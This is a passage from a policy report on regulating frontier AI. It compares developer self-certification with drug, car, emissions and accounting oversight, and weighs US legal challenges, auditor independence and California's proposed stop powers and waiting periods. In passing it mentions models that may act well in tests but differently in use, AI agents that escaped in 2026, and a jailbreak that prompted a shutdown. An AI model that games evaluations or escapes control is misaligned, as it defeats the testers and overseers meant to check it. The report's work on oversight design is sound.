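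Self-certification works less well when a defect falls outside the standard tests. General Motors fitted millions of cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Some of its staff knew of problems with the switch about a decade before the 2014 recall. NHTSA had seen crash reports and twice decided against a formal investigation. The company's compensation fund linked the switch to 124 deaths. NHTSA fined the company $35 million, the legal maximum at the time, for reporting the defect late. The company later paid $900 million to settle a criminal case.

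Volkswagen's diesel scandal was a failure of government approval, though people sometimes cite it as a failure of self-certification. American law does require an emissions certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before a car is sold, and Volkswagen had one, along with European type approval. Software in about 11 million of its cars worldwide recognised the fixed pattern of a laboratory test and turned the pollution controls up, then turned them down on the road.

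Outsiders found the discrepancy by testing cars on ordinary roads instead of in a laboratory. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted three diesel cars with measuring equipment, and the two Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Californian and federal regulators then ran their own tests. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and carried out a recall that did not solve the problem. According to *Certified Safe*, regulators learned about the software in August 2015, when an employee defied his supervisors and disclosed it.

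By then the regulators were refusing to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. They had failed to catch the deception earlier despite their veto, but the veto gave the company a strong reason to stop lying, because it needed approval for its next models. American officials could then demand more than $20 billion in settlements.

European authorities had less excuse for missing the illegal software, because the European Commission's own scientists had reported in 2011 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. A European Parliament inquiry found that no authority in the EU had looked for it before the American case. National authorities had an interest in protecting their own carmakers, and manufacturers could choose which country to apply to for approval. The EU has since added road tests and allowed the Commission to test cars and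 fine manufacturers itself.

### Executives' signatures on company accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires a listed company's top executives to certify its financial reports. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can face 20 years in prison. Research on the act is the best available evidence of what a signature might add to an AI developer's safety framework.

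Investors' first reactions to certification were mixed. In the summer of 2002, regulators ordered executives at more than 900 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no unusual movement in share prices when they did. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) looked only at banks and found that their shares rose, with a larger effect at banks whose accounts were harder for outsiders to understand. If that finding is right, certification matters most when the public has the least ability to check a company's claims, which would apply to AI developers.

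In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, managers made less use of accounting judgments to flatter their profits. Instead they changed the business itself to reach their targets, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The resulting accounts are accurate, but the company may be worse off. An AI developer whose executives had to sign for test results might likewise stop exaggerating them and choose easier tests instead.

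It is hard to say how much of this the signatures caused, because the same act also created a regulator for auditors and required outside audits of large companies' internal controls. Those audits seem to have mattered. Bedard and Graham (2011), in *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies*, found that auditors, not the companies, had detected about three-quarters of the weaknesses still uncorrected at year-end. The companies also tended to rate the weaknesses as less serious than the auditors did.

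A signature gives an executive a reason to ask questions, but prosecutors have found the criminal penalty hard to use because a signature does not prove what the executive knew. The first chief executive tried under it was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. Five of its former chief financial officers pleaded guilty, but Scrushy said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

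### How frontier AI compares

| Case | Was there a test standard? | Was the harm reversible? | Who held the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Yes, for known kinds of harm | The company can withdraw the drug; many injuries are permanent | The company, but the FDA sees the trials and doctors see the patients |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes, but Boeing's description of MCAS kept it from closer scrutiny | Regulators could ground the fleet; 346 people had died | Mostly Boeing |
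| Car safety | Yes | Recalls fix the cars, not the injuries | The manufacturer, but anyone can buy and test a car |
| Diesel emissions | Yes, but software could recognise the test | Recalls and buybacks removed the cars; people had already breathed the pollution | The manufacturer, until outsiders measured on the road |
| Company accounts | Yes, accounting rules | Partly, through corrections and compensation | The company and its auditor |
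| Frontier AI | For some abilities, but not for catastrophic risk as a whole | A developer can switch off its own service but cannot retrieve stolen copies | Mostly the developer, especially before release |

Frontier AI is furthest behind on test standards. Evaluators can measure whether a model finds software flaws or answers questions about viruses, but no accepted score separates a safe model from a dangerous one. Even a good standard might not be enough. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised a test, but Carpenter and Ezell cite research suggesting that training could lead an advanced model to behave well in tests and differently in use without anyone at the company intending it. Testers would need to watch models doing ordinary work, as with the diesel cars.

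Anthropic switched off two models for every customer within hours in June 2026, while a car recall takes months and never reaches every owner. A frontier model may be the easiest of these products to withdraw when a flaw causes limited harm and someone notices it quickly, which favours attestation with a stop power. But withdrawal would not reverse the theft of a model's weights or a pandemic that has already begun. A developer also could not pay for such damage, and Shavell gave inability to pay as one reason to regulate before harm occurs.

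Who holds the data depends on whether the model is public. Outsiders can test a public model by questioning it, much as the West Virginia researchers tested Volkswagens by driving them, although the developer can monitor its customers and may change the model at any time. They cannot test a model that only the developer's staff use. A false statement about such a model also may not come to light on its own. A company that invents profits usually runs out of cash eventually, but a developer that overstates its safeguards may see nothing go wrong for years, until someone tries to get past them.

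## Could each requirement survive in US courts?

The First Amendment limits the government's power both to forbid speech and to compel it. A language model produces text, so a developer could challenge an approval requirement as a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it occurs. Drug and aircraft approvals seldom raise this question because those products do not express anything. A developer could also challenge a duty to publish a risk assessment as compelled speech. No court is known to have ruled on either argument in a case about a frontier AI law.

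### Is a model speech?

Suppose Congress created a licensing office, and the office refused to license a model because it gave too much help on a test about growing dangerous viruses. If the developer sued, the court would first ask whether the refusal restricted speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis that favours licensing, argues that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them, but probably doesn't protect weights, which are numbers that instruct a machine and that nobody reads.

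Mark and Scher rely mainly on *Bernstein v. Department of State*, in which a mathematician needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that his source code was protected expression. Mark and Scher also read the opinion as denying protection to object code, the machine-readable form that model weights resemble, but the panel expressly left that question open. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent. Other appeals courts have since held that code can be both expressive and functional, and that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

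The paper predicts that courts will protect a model's output as the speech of the person using it, but won't give the model itself rights. The best argument for protection is that the audience has a right to receive the output. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, regardless of what rights its senders had. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a language model's output is speech.

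The government would therefore argue that the licence covers only the weights. The developer would reply that its customers cannot get the text without the weights, and a court might well agree.

### Content, function and scrutiny

If the court finds that the licence restricts speech, it next asks whether the rule is content-based, meaning that it singles out a subject or a message. A content-based rule faces "strict scrutiny", which requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Rules seldom survive this test. A content-neutral rule faces "intermediate scrutiny", which requires only a substantial relation to an important interest, and rules often survive it.

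A requirement to keep weights on secure servers is content-neutral. The virus test is harder to classify. Mark and Scher argue that safety tests are meant to detect dangerous conduct, such as scheming, but concede that the tests work by evaluating text and that a court could call them content-based. They also acknowledge that safety training can shift a model's political leanings, which would help a developer claim that the government was shaping opinions.

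Courts have repeatedly upheld restrictions on software because of what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. In *United States v. Alavi* (2008), a judge let the government prosecute an engineer for exporting nuclear simulation software, despite his argument that code is speech.

The government could also win under strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let it bar a charity from training two designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. The paper says that help with biological weapons closely matches that case, but that loss of control is a weaker match because a judge may find the risk too speculative. The escapes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 have since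 given the government better evidence on loss of control, though nobody is known to have died in them.

### What a licensing law would need

Prior restraints come in two kinds, and the difference matters to legislatures. A "classic" restraint is a direct order not to publish. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Lawyers read the case as allowing such an order only if publication threatens "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The government rarely meets that test. It did in 1979, when a district judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher conclude that a law classifying AI research would face this test because it would forbid scientists to publish their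 findings.

A licensing scheme is an "administrative" restraint, which can be lawful if it follows the right procedure. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a state board that censored films. In the paper's summary of the doctrine, the licensing office must have clear standards, decide promptly, allow court review, and justify any refusal. A content-neutral permit scheme does not need all of these safeguards.

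The last safeguard fits badly with pre-approval, which requires the developer to prove its case. If the government had to prove danger by a fixed date, the system would look more like US drug law before 1962.

*FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), a later case about licences for sex-related businesses, offers a possible exception. Three justices said the city did not have to carry that burden, for two reasons. The applicants had a livelihood at stake and would fight a refusal themselves, as a frontier developer surely would. The city was also not judging the content of particular works, whereas an office that reads a model's answers might be.

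Replacing the licence with a power to halt models would not avoid the problem, because the Supreme Court has called court injunctions classic examples of prior restraint. If models are speech, an order to halt one could face a stricter test than a well-designed licence. The nonprofits in Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026), who want a court to stop new models, could face the same objection.

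Mark and Scher expect administrative law to be a bigger obstacle to licensing than the First Amendment. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a federal agency has needed clear authority from Congress to settle questions of major economic or political importance. Under *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own powers. A president therefore probably cannot create a licensing office under existing statutes, and the export-control order of June 2026 was open to similar legal doubts.

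Even with a new statute, the office would have to write rules. White House review can take 90 days, public comment 30 to 180 days, and a second review another 90. If both reviews took the full 90 days, the process would take between seven months and a year, not counting drafting, and the tests might be out of date by then. Congress can exempt an agency from most of these steps, and the paper urges it to do so.

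### When a company must publish its own judgment

Attestation faces the opposite complaint, that the state is forcing a company to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests. The most lenient comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), about a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees but did not mention that they might owe court costs. Under that test, a state may compel a commercial disclosure that is "purely factual and uncontroversial" if it is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. The *Central Hudson* test, also for commercial speech, further requires that the rule directly advance that interest and go no further than necessary. If the speech is not commercial, strict scrutiny normally applies.

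A test score suits *Zauderer* well because it is a fact, unlike a statement that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is a judgment. Courts have also read "uncontroversial" more strictly since 2018. The Ninth Circuit upheld a notice about mobile-phone radiation in 2019, but courts later struck down cancer warnings for two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the risk, and experts disagree at least as much about catastrophic risk from AI.

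In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked two California reporting duties that resemble parts of SB 53. One made social media companies report how they dealt with hate speech and misinformation, though the panel suggested that a state could require them to publish policies they already had. The other made online services assess the risks their products posed to children, and the court applied strict scrutiny because companies had to "opine" on harm. Companies gave those assessments only to the state, and only on request, so keeping SB 53's internal-use summaries confidential may not protect them from the same objection.

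The closest precedent is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a climate case the Ninth Circuit decided on 9 November 2026. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) reports that a divided panel let California keep requiring large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The majority treated these figures as commercial speech and credited studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. It found two other duties probably unconstitutional: reporting suppliers' and customers' emissions, and publishing a report on the financial risks of climate change.

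According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the Ninth Circuit rejected the risk reports because companies had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to make value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject within a state-prescribed framework.

A summary of catastrophic risk is also a prediction, and much of that risk depends on what other people do with the model. In SB 53's favour, the summary concerns the developer's own product, describes assessments the developer made, and does not have to adopt any of the state's views. No court has weighed these points, so the comparisons below are only inferences from Ninth Circuit cases.

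| Duty on a large developer | What it has to state | Closest Ninth Circuit ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about a model, such as its release date and intended uses | Facts about its own product | A company's own emissions: probably lawful |
| Safety framework | Its own policies, on topics the state chose | Content-moderation reports: blocked, though existing policies might be different |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Test results and a judgment about them | Climate-risk and child-risk reports: blocked |
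| Critical safety incident report | Mostly facts, but sometimes whether risk has materially risen | None close |

If strict scrutiny applied, California would have to show that no less restrictive measure would work. In the climate case, the court thought the state could have regulated emissions directly. By the same reasoning, a court could tell California to set safety standards for models instead of making developers write about risk. That would push the state towards the stronger mechanism. California also has no study showing that safety frameworks prevent disasters, whereas in the climate case it had evidence that reporting reduced emissions.

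The bans on false statements are safer from challenge, at least for marketing, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. The Supreme Court has been more protective of false statements outside commerce, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) it struck down a law against lying about military medals. A chief executive's mistaken forecast in an interview might therefore have a constitutional defence as well as SB 53's good-faith exemption.

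### The lawsuits so far

The AI case most likely to settle some of these questions is a challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, filed the suit in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports the company's claim that the law destroys trade secrets.

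Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes his reasoning that the summaries are commercial speech because they help people choose between models. But Sokhansanj and Arnold note that he applied *Central Hudson* instead of the more lenient *Zauderer*, which the Supreme Court has used only for misleading advertising. He found it too early to say whether the law demanded more than necessary, and warned that xAI might still win. The company asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse him on 18 November. The court had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

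Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act, while a win on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten them less. People on California's side told the outlet they thought a loss was unlikely. The climate ruling supports their optimism about AB 2013, because Ninth Circuit panels normally have to follow earlier rulings and a training-data summary is mostly factual. The ruling is less encouraging for SB 53, so California could win this case and still be vulnerable to a challenge over risk assessments.

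The federal government has joined one challenge to a state AI law. xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over its algorithmic discrimination law, and the Justice Department intervened later that month. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains that the department's complaint rests on equal protection and alleges that the law compels discrimination by race and sex. That argument has little bearing on SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risks.

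As of early December 2026, neither the Justice Department nor any developer is known to have sued over the three states' frontier laws. Some developers have little wish to sue. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen it. But a company could raise the First Amendment as a defence against a fine, so the first attempt to enforce SB 53 may produce the first ruling on whether the law violates it.

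### Federal preemption

Valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. This is called preemption. Congress can state in a law that it overrides state laws. Courts can also infer that Congress intended this if a company cannot obey both laws, if the state law obstructs the federal one, or if federal rules cover the subject so thoroughly that states cannot add their own.

A federal licensing law with no preemption clause would probably leave state disclosure duties in force, because a developer could obtain the licence and still publish its report. A state licensing requirement would be more vulnerable, because if California refused a model that a federal office had approved, a court could easily find that the state was obstructing the federal decision.

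The president cannot preempt state law merely by announcing a policy. President Trump signed an order in December 2025, and the attorney general followed it in January with a memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), that set up a group to challenge state AI laws. According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, a state law stops applying only after the Commerce Department refers it, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction.

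Mondaq's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* lists interference with interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal law among the task force's possible arguments. Both look hard to use against SB 53. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states. Congress has passed no general frontier-model safety law that SB 53 could conflict with, and the testing scheme in Trump's June order is voluntary.

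Congress could remove these doubts with an express clause, like the three-year bar on state laws about model development that Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes. But the First Amendment binds Congress too, so the bill's risk disclosure requirements could face the same challenge as SB 53. If a court blocked those requirements but left the bar on state laws in place, developers would have no duty to publish risk assessments under federal or state law.

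## Can outside checks work without a general approval requirement?

Outside checks can probably fix much of what is weak about attestation if the developer does not choose the checker and somebody can act on a bad result. Illinois requires an annual audit, the only compulsory one in American frontier AI law, but lets the developer choose the auditor. Two bills that California lawmakers introduced on 7 December 2026 would go further. One would place state-assigned assessors inside the companies and let an official halt a model. The other would make the biggest developers wait before using a new model for their own research, which comes close to pre-approval.

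### Audits that leave the developer free to proceed

Under the Illinois law, a large developer will hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, which mostly means keeping the promises in its own framework. The developer can keep training and releasing models during the audit, and a bad result does not suspend anything.

Such an audit would still fill a gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that nobody systematically checks compliance with California's SB 53, so the attorney general has to wait for a tip. An auditor who reads the unredacted documents could notice that a company never ran a test it had promised, and would have to explain the omission in writing. The auditor could not object that the promised test was too easy. The standard of "substantial" compliance also gives the auditor some leeway. A company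 that skipped its biological weapons test but ran the other nineteen tests it promised has arguably complied.

The audit may also come late. If a developer skipped a test before releasing a model in February 2028, an auditor who examined the year's work the following January would find the omission eleven months after the release. By then the company might have replaced the model twice. The attorney general could still fine the company, and its staff would expect another audit the next year.

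California has chosen to regulate the auditors. In *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) noted in mid-September that Governor Newsom had already signed bills on independent audits. State senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that can assess AI models for safety and risk. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

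Neither law seems to require a frontier developer to undergo an audit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, describes minimum standards that apply only when another state statute calls for an audit. Newsom's advisers recommended mandatory third-party oversight two months after he signed the bills, which suggests that the bills did not already require it.

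Under a voluntary scheme, the developer picks its verifier and can keep selling its model in the meantime. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who advised on the November recommendations, has long argued for a market of private regulators that the government licenses and requires to meet targets. A private body can update a test faster than an agency can rewrite a rule. Competition might produce better tests, but it might also reward the most lenient verifier. A state could withdraw lenient verifiers' licences when the models they passed cause trouble, but for a catastrophic risk that would be too late.

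### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on who should choose an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain plants to have outside environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

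The experiment began in 2009, lasted two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules, and the other 240 continued as before. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors at random instead of letting plants pick them, and a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent technicians then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

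Auditors working under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more honestly when the plant was not their customer.

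Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. The effect was moderate, but it came entirely from better information, because the pollution limits and penalties had not changed. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment as policy in 2015.

An auditor chosen by an AI developer faces much the same temptation. Perhaps a dozen companies will need the Illinois audit, so an audit firm could lose a large part of its business if one client left. Nobody has shown that AI auditors would slant their reports as the Gujarat auditors did, and a firm with an international reputation has more to lose from a scandal. But the Gujarat auditors were licensed professionals, and the state had required their audits for years before anyone measured how misleading they were.

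The Gujarat experiment changed several things together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. This matters for AI because some audit judgments are hard to check by repeating them. A second technician can put a probe in the same chimney, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. An AI audit scheme that borrowed from Gujarat would start with the parts that do allow repetition, such as rerunning a sample of the developer's tests or checking from the logs that the developer ran them on the final model.

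Illinois could adopt most of this with modest amendments. It already charges large developers for the cost of running the act, so it could collect the audit fee the same way, pay the auditors itself and assign them to developers. It could draw candidates from California's new register. With only three or four qualified firms, random assignment would matter less than it did in Gujarat, but developers could at least no longer drop an auditor who found a problem.

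*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), which reports a second experiment by the same four researchers, gives a reason not to rely on random checks alone. Gujarat's regulator roughly doubled its inspections of some plants but had to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself. The researchers estimated that the chosen visits reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. An auditor who checks an AI company against a fixed checklist could likewise miss problems that a well-informed person would look for first, which is one argument for keeping an assessor inside the company.

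### State-assigned evaluators

In September 2026, after AI agents escaped that summer, Governor Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws, and his Government Operations Agency published its recommendations on 18 November. The governor's accompanying press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists the main ones. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, whereas SB 53 lets each developer write its own. Companies would undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. They would also need verified plans for shutting a model down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

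The press release's phrase "verification through all stages" leaves open whether a company must pass the independent tests before moving from training to deployment. If it must, the requirement amounts to pre-approval, because the outside tester holds a veto, like the state-accredited auditors an Assembly committee proposed for SB 1047 in June 2024. If the company may deploy while the tests are still running, the tests are a form of audit.

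Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation. He said companies "do not get to grade their own safety", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, wanted Newsom to call a special session or act under his existing powers instead of waiting.

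Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would write much of this into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a commentary on both December bills, describes it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". The bill would lower the threshold for a frontier model from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, the figure the EU already uses. It would also count recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, as a catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the strongest duties would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. Unlike SB 53's revenue test, this spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with few customers.

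AB 1 would also require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before they use it internally or release it. The developer carries out the assessment, and Bauer-Kahan's office describes no step at which an official has to approve it, so the company can proceed once it finishes, without any action by the state. The requirement is therefore an attestation, though its timing is useful because the developer cannot leave the assessment until afterwards. SB 53 has no such rule for internal use unless the company commits to one in its framework.

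Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a slightly stronger requirement, that developers "assess and address" severe threats. If the final text makes "address" an enforceable duty, a court could later find that a company had used a model without addressing a danger it knew about. AB 1 would then set a legal standard for release, as SB 1047 did.

The evaluators could lead developers to make that judgment more honestly. The state would assign them instead of the company, which removes the conflict of interest that corrupted the Gujarat audits. They would be present before a release, when a warning can still change the decision. An evaluator who attended the meeting where staff discussed an alarming test result would know about it, while a yearly auditor might never think to ask for it. An evaluator bound by confidentiality could also read the kind of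 evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November study and tell officials whether the public summary was fair.

Other industries have used resident inspectors for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at each operating nuclear power plant in the United States and rotates them out within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. But supervision can fail if nobody forces a company to fix the problems that supervisors find. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Similarly, an AI evaluator with no way to reach someone who can intervene could document problems with a release but not stop it.

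### Powers to stop a model

Under AB 1, California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, which Newsweek reports could suspend a model's training, use or release. Bauer-Kahan's office describes the orders as a way to contain a critical safety incident or to make a company disclose information about one. Developers could continue their work without general approval unless they received an order.

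The definition of an incident therefore determines how early the state could act. AB 1 would widen it to include losses of control like those of the summer, in which nobody died. It would also shorten the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 24 hours, or to one hour if lives are at imminent risk. The shorter deadline matters because an emergency power is of little use if the office learns of the emergency two weeks later.

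Three federal proposals would also affect who can stop a model, although none of them is law. The Senate negotiators' draft from September would give the federal government power to block unsafe models. The sponsors of the best-known House proposal, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, call it the Great American AI Act. It has no bill number because it is only a discussion draft and has not been introduced. The next Congress, which begins on 3 January 2027, would have to take it up from the beginning.

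The most important part of the House draft for California is a three-year bar on states enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Newsweek notes that this could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements for testing and controlling AI development. The bar would very likely block an order from the Office of Emergency Services to suspend a training run. If Congress passed it without creating a working federal power to stop a model, the country could have less authority to halt one than California alone might have by next summer.

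The third proposal is a leaked draft from Anthropic, under which the government could stop a model that threatened imminent harm to 50 people or $1 billion in damage. These thresholds closely match the ones in the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk. But the state laws cover risks that are foreseeable and material, and imminence is much harder to prove. The Hugging Face attack would probably not have qualified, since it injured nobody and there is no sign of damage on that scale. The jailbreak that led the Commerce Department to shut off Fable in June probably would not have qualified either, if Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things.

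Critics say the draft would make it harder to stop a model than it is now. They have a point if the comparison is with June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Lutnick halted two models with a letter that contained no evidence. Anthropic has asked since June for a fair statutory way to block unsafe releases. A clear statute would also be easier for the government to defend in court than an export-control rule that may not cover the use of a model. Whether stopping a model would become harder depends largely on whether the new power would replace the old ones. If officials kept their export controls alongside it, stopping a model would become easier in the worst cases and no harder in the rest.

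Any stop power puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas pre-approval puts it on the developer. How heavy that burden should be is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that a model will cause a disaster that a temporary halt would prevent, *H* the cost of the disaster, and *D* the cost of the halt. Halting the model reduces losses on average if

p × H > D

Suppose a two-week halt would cost a developer and its customers $200 million. Halting the model to prevent a $10 billion cyberattack would be worthwhile even if the attack had only a 2% chance of happening. For a $1 trillion pandemic, a 0.02% chance would be enough. Civil courts normally require a probability above 50%, and a judge might read "imminent" as requiring even more. A threshold that high would forbid many halts that are worth their cost.

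But officials can use the same arithmetic to justify almost anything, because they can always imagine a large enough *H*. Nobody can measure *p* for a frontier model, and an administration with a grudge against a company could easily assert a number. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes the power in California's November recommendations as covering systems that officials "deem dangerous". On its own, that wording would hardly limit the power.

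Courts handle this with temporary restraining orders. A federal judge can issue one on thin evidence and without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days, and a longer order requires a hearing and better proof. A stop power could likewise have a low standard of evidence for the first few days and a higher one after that. Short orders keep *D* small, which makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. Fable was off for 18 days without a hearing, so this rule would have forced the government to justify the stop or end it a little sooner.

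### SB 27 and the waiting period

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is the stronger of the two December bills. State senator Josh Becker introduced it, and Attorney General Bonta is sponsoring both it and AB 1. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe its terms in detail in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill because they think it could slow AI development, and they have advised one of its sponsors, but they are frank about its faults.

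The bill would restrict only "very large" developers, those that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. From 1 April 2027, it would cap the share of their computing power they could devote to frontier research and require them to wait before using a new model to do that research. The bill does not yet specify the cap or the length of the wait.

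Suppose the legislature chose a 90-day wait and a company finished a model on 1 June. The company could sell the model that day, and it could also test it, keep training it, or use it for safety and security work. But it could not let the model run experiments or write code for the next frontier model until 30 August. If the company altered the model's weights on 15 July, it could not use the altered version for that work until 13 October.

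This reverses the usual order, in which a company's own researchers have a model for months before the public does. It also gives outsiders time to find a flaw before the company uses the model to build its successor. The wait would slow development more as AI took over more of the research. If each generation of models is built using the previous one and takes twelve months, a three-month wait lengthens the cycle by a quarter. If automation cut the building time to three months, the same wait would double the cycle, and the company would produce two generations a year instead of four.

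A waiting period resembles pre-approval because the developer has to stop at a fixed point, whatever it thinks of its own model. But nobody has to approve the model when the period ends. Unless an official intervenes, a dangerous model becomes available for research on day 90, just as a harmless one does. American drug law before 1962 worked similarly.

The Office of Emergency Services could object in a sense, because from July 2027 it could require a minimum share of computing power for safety work and limit the rate of AI progress in other ways. Newsweek reports that it could also delay or limit the internal use of models that automate AI research. Mowshowitz reads the bill as allowing outright limits on the speed of AI progress, and even absolute limits on capability. If the office set such a limit and let companies exceed it only with its consent, that would in effect be a pre-approval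 requirement. It would apply to research inside the company, where such a requirement is hardest to set up.

The cap on research computing, by contrast, is a quota that involves no judgment about any particular model. Because the cap is a percentage, the amount of research computing it allows changes with the size of the company. At a cap of 40%, a developer with a million chips could use 400,000 for research. If it bought another 500,000 chips to serve its customers, it could use 200,000 more for research. The cap would be most restrictive at first, for companies that now use most of their computing power for research.

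The cap would also depend on attestation for its first eighteen months. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divided their computing power, what their models could do, and how much their staff thought AI was speeding them up. White mentions in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that independent evaluators would verify the reports, but according to Lifland and colleagues that duty starts only on 1 October 2028. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit the reports, and each developer could choose how to measure its own computing, including by the method that made the share used for research look smallest.

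The penalties would at least be serious. For each day of each violation, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The bill also leaves that percentage blank, but at 0.1%, a company with Anthropic's recent revenue of about $68 billion a year would risk about $68 million a day for each violation. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, however long the violation lasts.

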